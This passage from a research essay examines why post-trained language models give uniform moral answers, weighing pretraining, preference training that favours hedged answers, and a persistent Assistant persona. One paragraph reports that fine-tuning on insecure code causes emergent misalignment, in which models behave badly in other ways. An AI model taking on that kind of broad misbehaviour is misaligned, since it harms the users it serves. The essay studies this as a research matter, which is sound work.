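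Six of the nine uniform answers, including the one about pushing the man, stayed the same when the order of the options changed, so position explains only some of them. Option order still affects small models. Qwen3-8B passed Andersen and Dichas's attention check 99% of the time with the answers numbered as usual, but 30% of the time when they reversed the numbering. Anyone who measures a model's default answers should therefore vary the order of the options before describing the result as a moral outlook.

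### Cause one: text by many writers

The first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, rewards reproducing the real proportions of different views, as ordinary fine-tuning on philosophers' answers would. A model that has completed only this stage, called a base model, should therefore produce a variety of views. This counts against the common explanation that the generic voice is an average of the millions of writers a model was trained on.

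Base models give varied answers. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) asked two versions of Qwen3-14B 200 questions ten times each. The base model's ten answers fell into 9.26 distinct groups on average. The version trained further to be an assistant averaged 3.58, and on 28.5% of questions all ten of its answers fell into one group. The questions were factual and the groups depended on shared wording, so the result doesn't measure moral disagreement, but it does make pretraining an unlikely source of the sameness.

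The default voice's views could still come from the training text. Park and colleagues guessed that GPT-3.5's conservative leanings came from the internet. Most of the newer models lean the other way, although much of their training text is presumably the same. This suggests that later training can change a model's leanings.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues made a more direct comparison by giving the Primals Inventory to Llama 3.1 70B before and after its later training. The base model scored within the human range on every scale except "enticing", where it scored slightly below. After later training, its scores for "good", "safe" and "alive" also fell below the human range. The researchers suggest that a model trained to anticipate harm in users' requests may come to describe the world as more dangerous.

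The base model's scores may look human-like because it answered more or less at random. Random answers average 2.5 on every scale. If the human range is one standard deviation either side of the average, as in the paper's charts, 2.5 falls inside it for "safe" and "alive", just below it for "good" and further below it for "enticing". The base model's results were not far from that pattern. If it had no settled view of the world, later training gave it a gloomy view instead of replacing a human one. Either way, the gloom appeared after the first stage of training, at least in this one pair of models.

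### Cause two: rewarding what most raters like

In a typical later stage of training, raters compare answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Suppose ten raters score three answers about euthanasia from 1 to 5. Five of them give "allow it" a 5 and "forbid it" a 1, and the other five do the reverse. All ten give "it depends on the safeguards" a 3.5. The two firm answers average 3, so the hedged answer has the highest average even though no rater scored it highest.

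Kim and colleagues found this incentive in two reward models, which are programs trained on people's preferences that developers can use in place of raters. Given human essays from the same debate, one favoured arguments that others had also made over unique ones in 74.7% of debates, and the other did so in 67%. When a person and a model had made the same main argument, both programs preferred the model's essay in every debate. Kim and colleagues did not train a model on these preferences, so they showed what such training would reward, but not how much of the sameness it has caused.

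Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, compared models trained only to follow instructions with models also trained on preferences. The models also trained on preferences generally showed less variety in their concepts, and none of the models was as varied as people. This study did not test moral views, but Shi and Haupt's experiment partly did, and there too training on preferred answers reduced the variance among simulated philosophers.

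Raters' preferences are a weaker explanation of the tilt. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the values that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models expressed during later training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, generally set those values, and training on preferences afterwards seldom changed them. So the people or models who write the example answers may influence the default voice's views more than raters do, and the raters' main effect may be to make the same answers more frequent.

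### Cause three: an assistant that stays on stage

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, describe the persona selection model, a theory that a model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, a helpful Assistant. They also cite Lu and colleagues, who found a pattern in a model's internal activity that tracks how strongly it is expressing this character. If the Assistant persists during role-play, a model asked to speak as a priest answers as the Assistant imitating a priest.

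The essays provide some support. Kim and colleagues gave models a human writer's main argument, background and tone, and asked for an essay from that person's perspective. Among essays that shared a main argument, 41% of the supporting points were unique when real writers wrote them, compared with 18.4% when one model wrote as each of those writers in turn. Something of the model persisted from one writer to the next, though it need not have been the Assistant. Nobody tested a base model, which might also repeat itself if given the same instructions.

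Costa and Vicente found that further training affects role-play even when the training has nothing to do with characters. They trained four models on ordinary, secure computer code, then had them answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire as 100 personas. A measure of how consistent each persona's repeated answers were fell by 60% on average. Training on insecure code, which also makes models behave badly in other ways, reduced it by 75%.

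A direct test would record Lu and colleagues' Assistant pattern while a model plays the priest. If the priest's verdicts moved towards the default whenever the pattern grew stronger, that would be good evidence for this cause. If they moved just as often when the pattern was weak, something else would have to explain the shift.

### Comparing models before and after

The three causes would produce changes at different points in training, so the best evidence would come from giving one model the same moral questions after every stage. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) comes closest. It compared five small models before and after alignment on everyday moral dilemmas and found little change in the diversity of their arguments, which is some evidence against later training as the only cause. However, it measured diversity by how much text was shared among arguments that appealed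 to the same value, so a model could keep the same variety of arguments and still reach the same verdict every time.

No published study appears to have measured how the variety of a model's moral verdicts changes at each stage of training. Such a study is possible, because the developers of the open model Olmo 3 have released intermediate versions. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) uses 13 of them, all descended from one base model. Some were trained only on example answers, others also on preferences, and six were trained by reward directly from the base model.

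Researchers could give all 13 the quarrels that Xiao and colleagues used, first with no persona and then with the same set of characters, repeating each question to separate the character's effect from random variation. If the verdicts became less varied after training on example answers, developers would need to look for a remedy in who writes those examples. If this happened only after training on preferences, developers could try rewarding a range of answers in proportion to the number of raters who favour each. If the base model's characters already agreed with one another, changing only the later training would probably not be enough.
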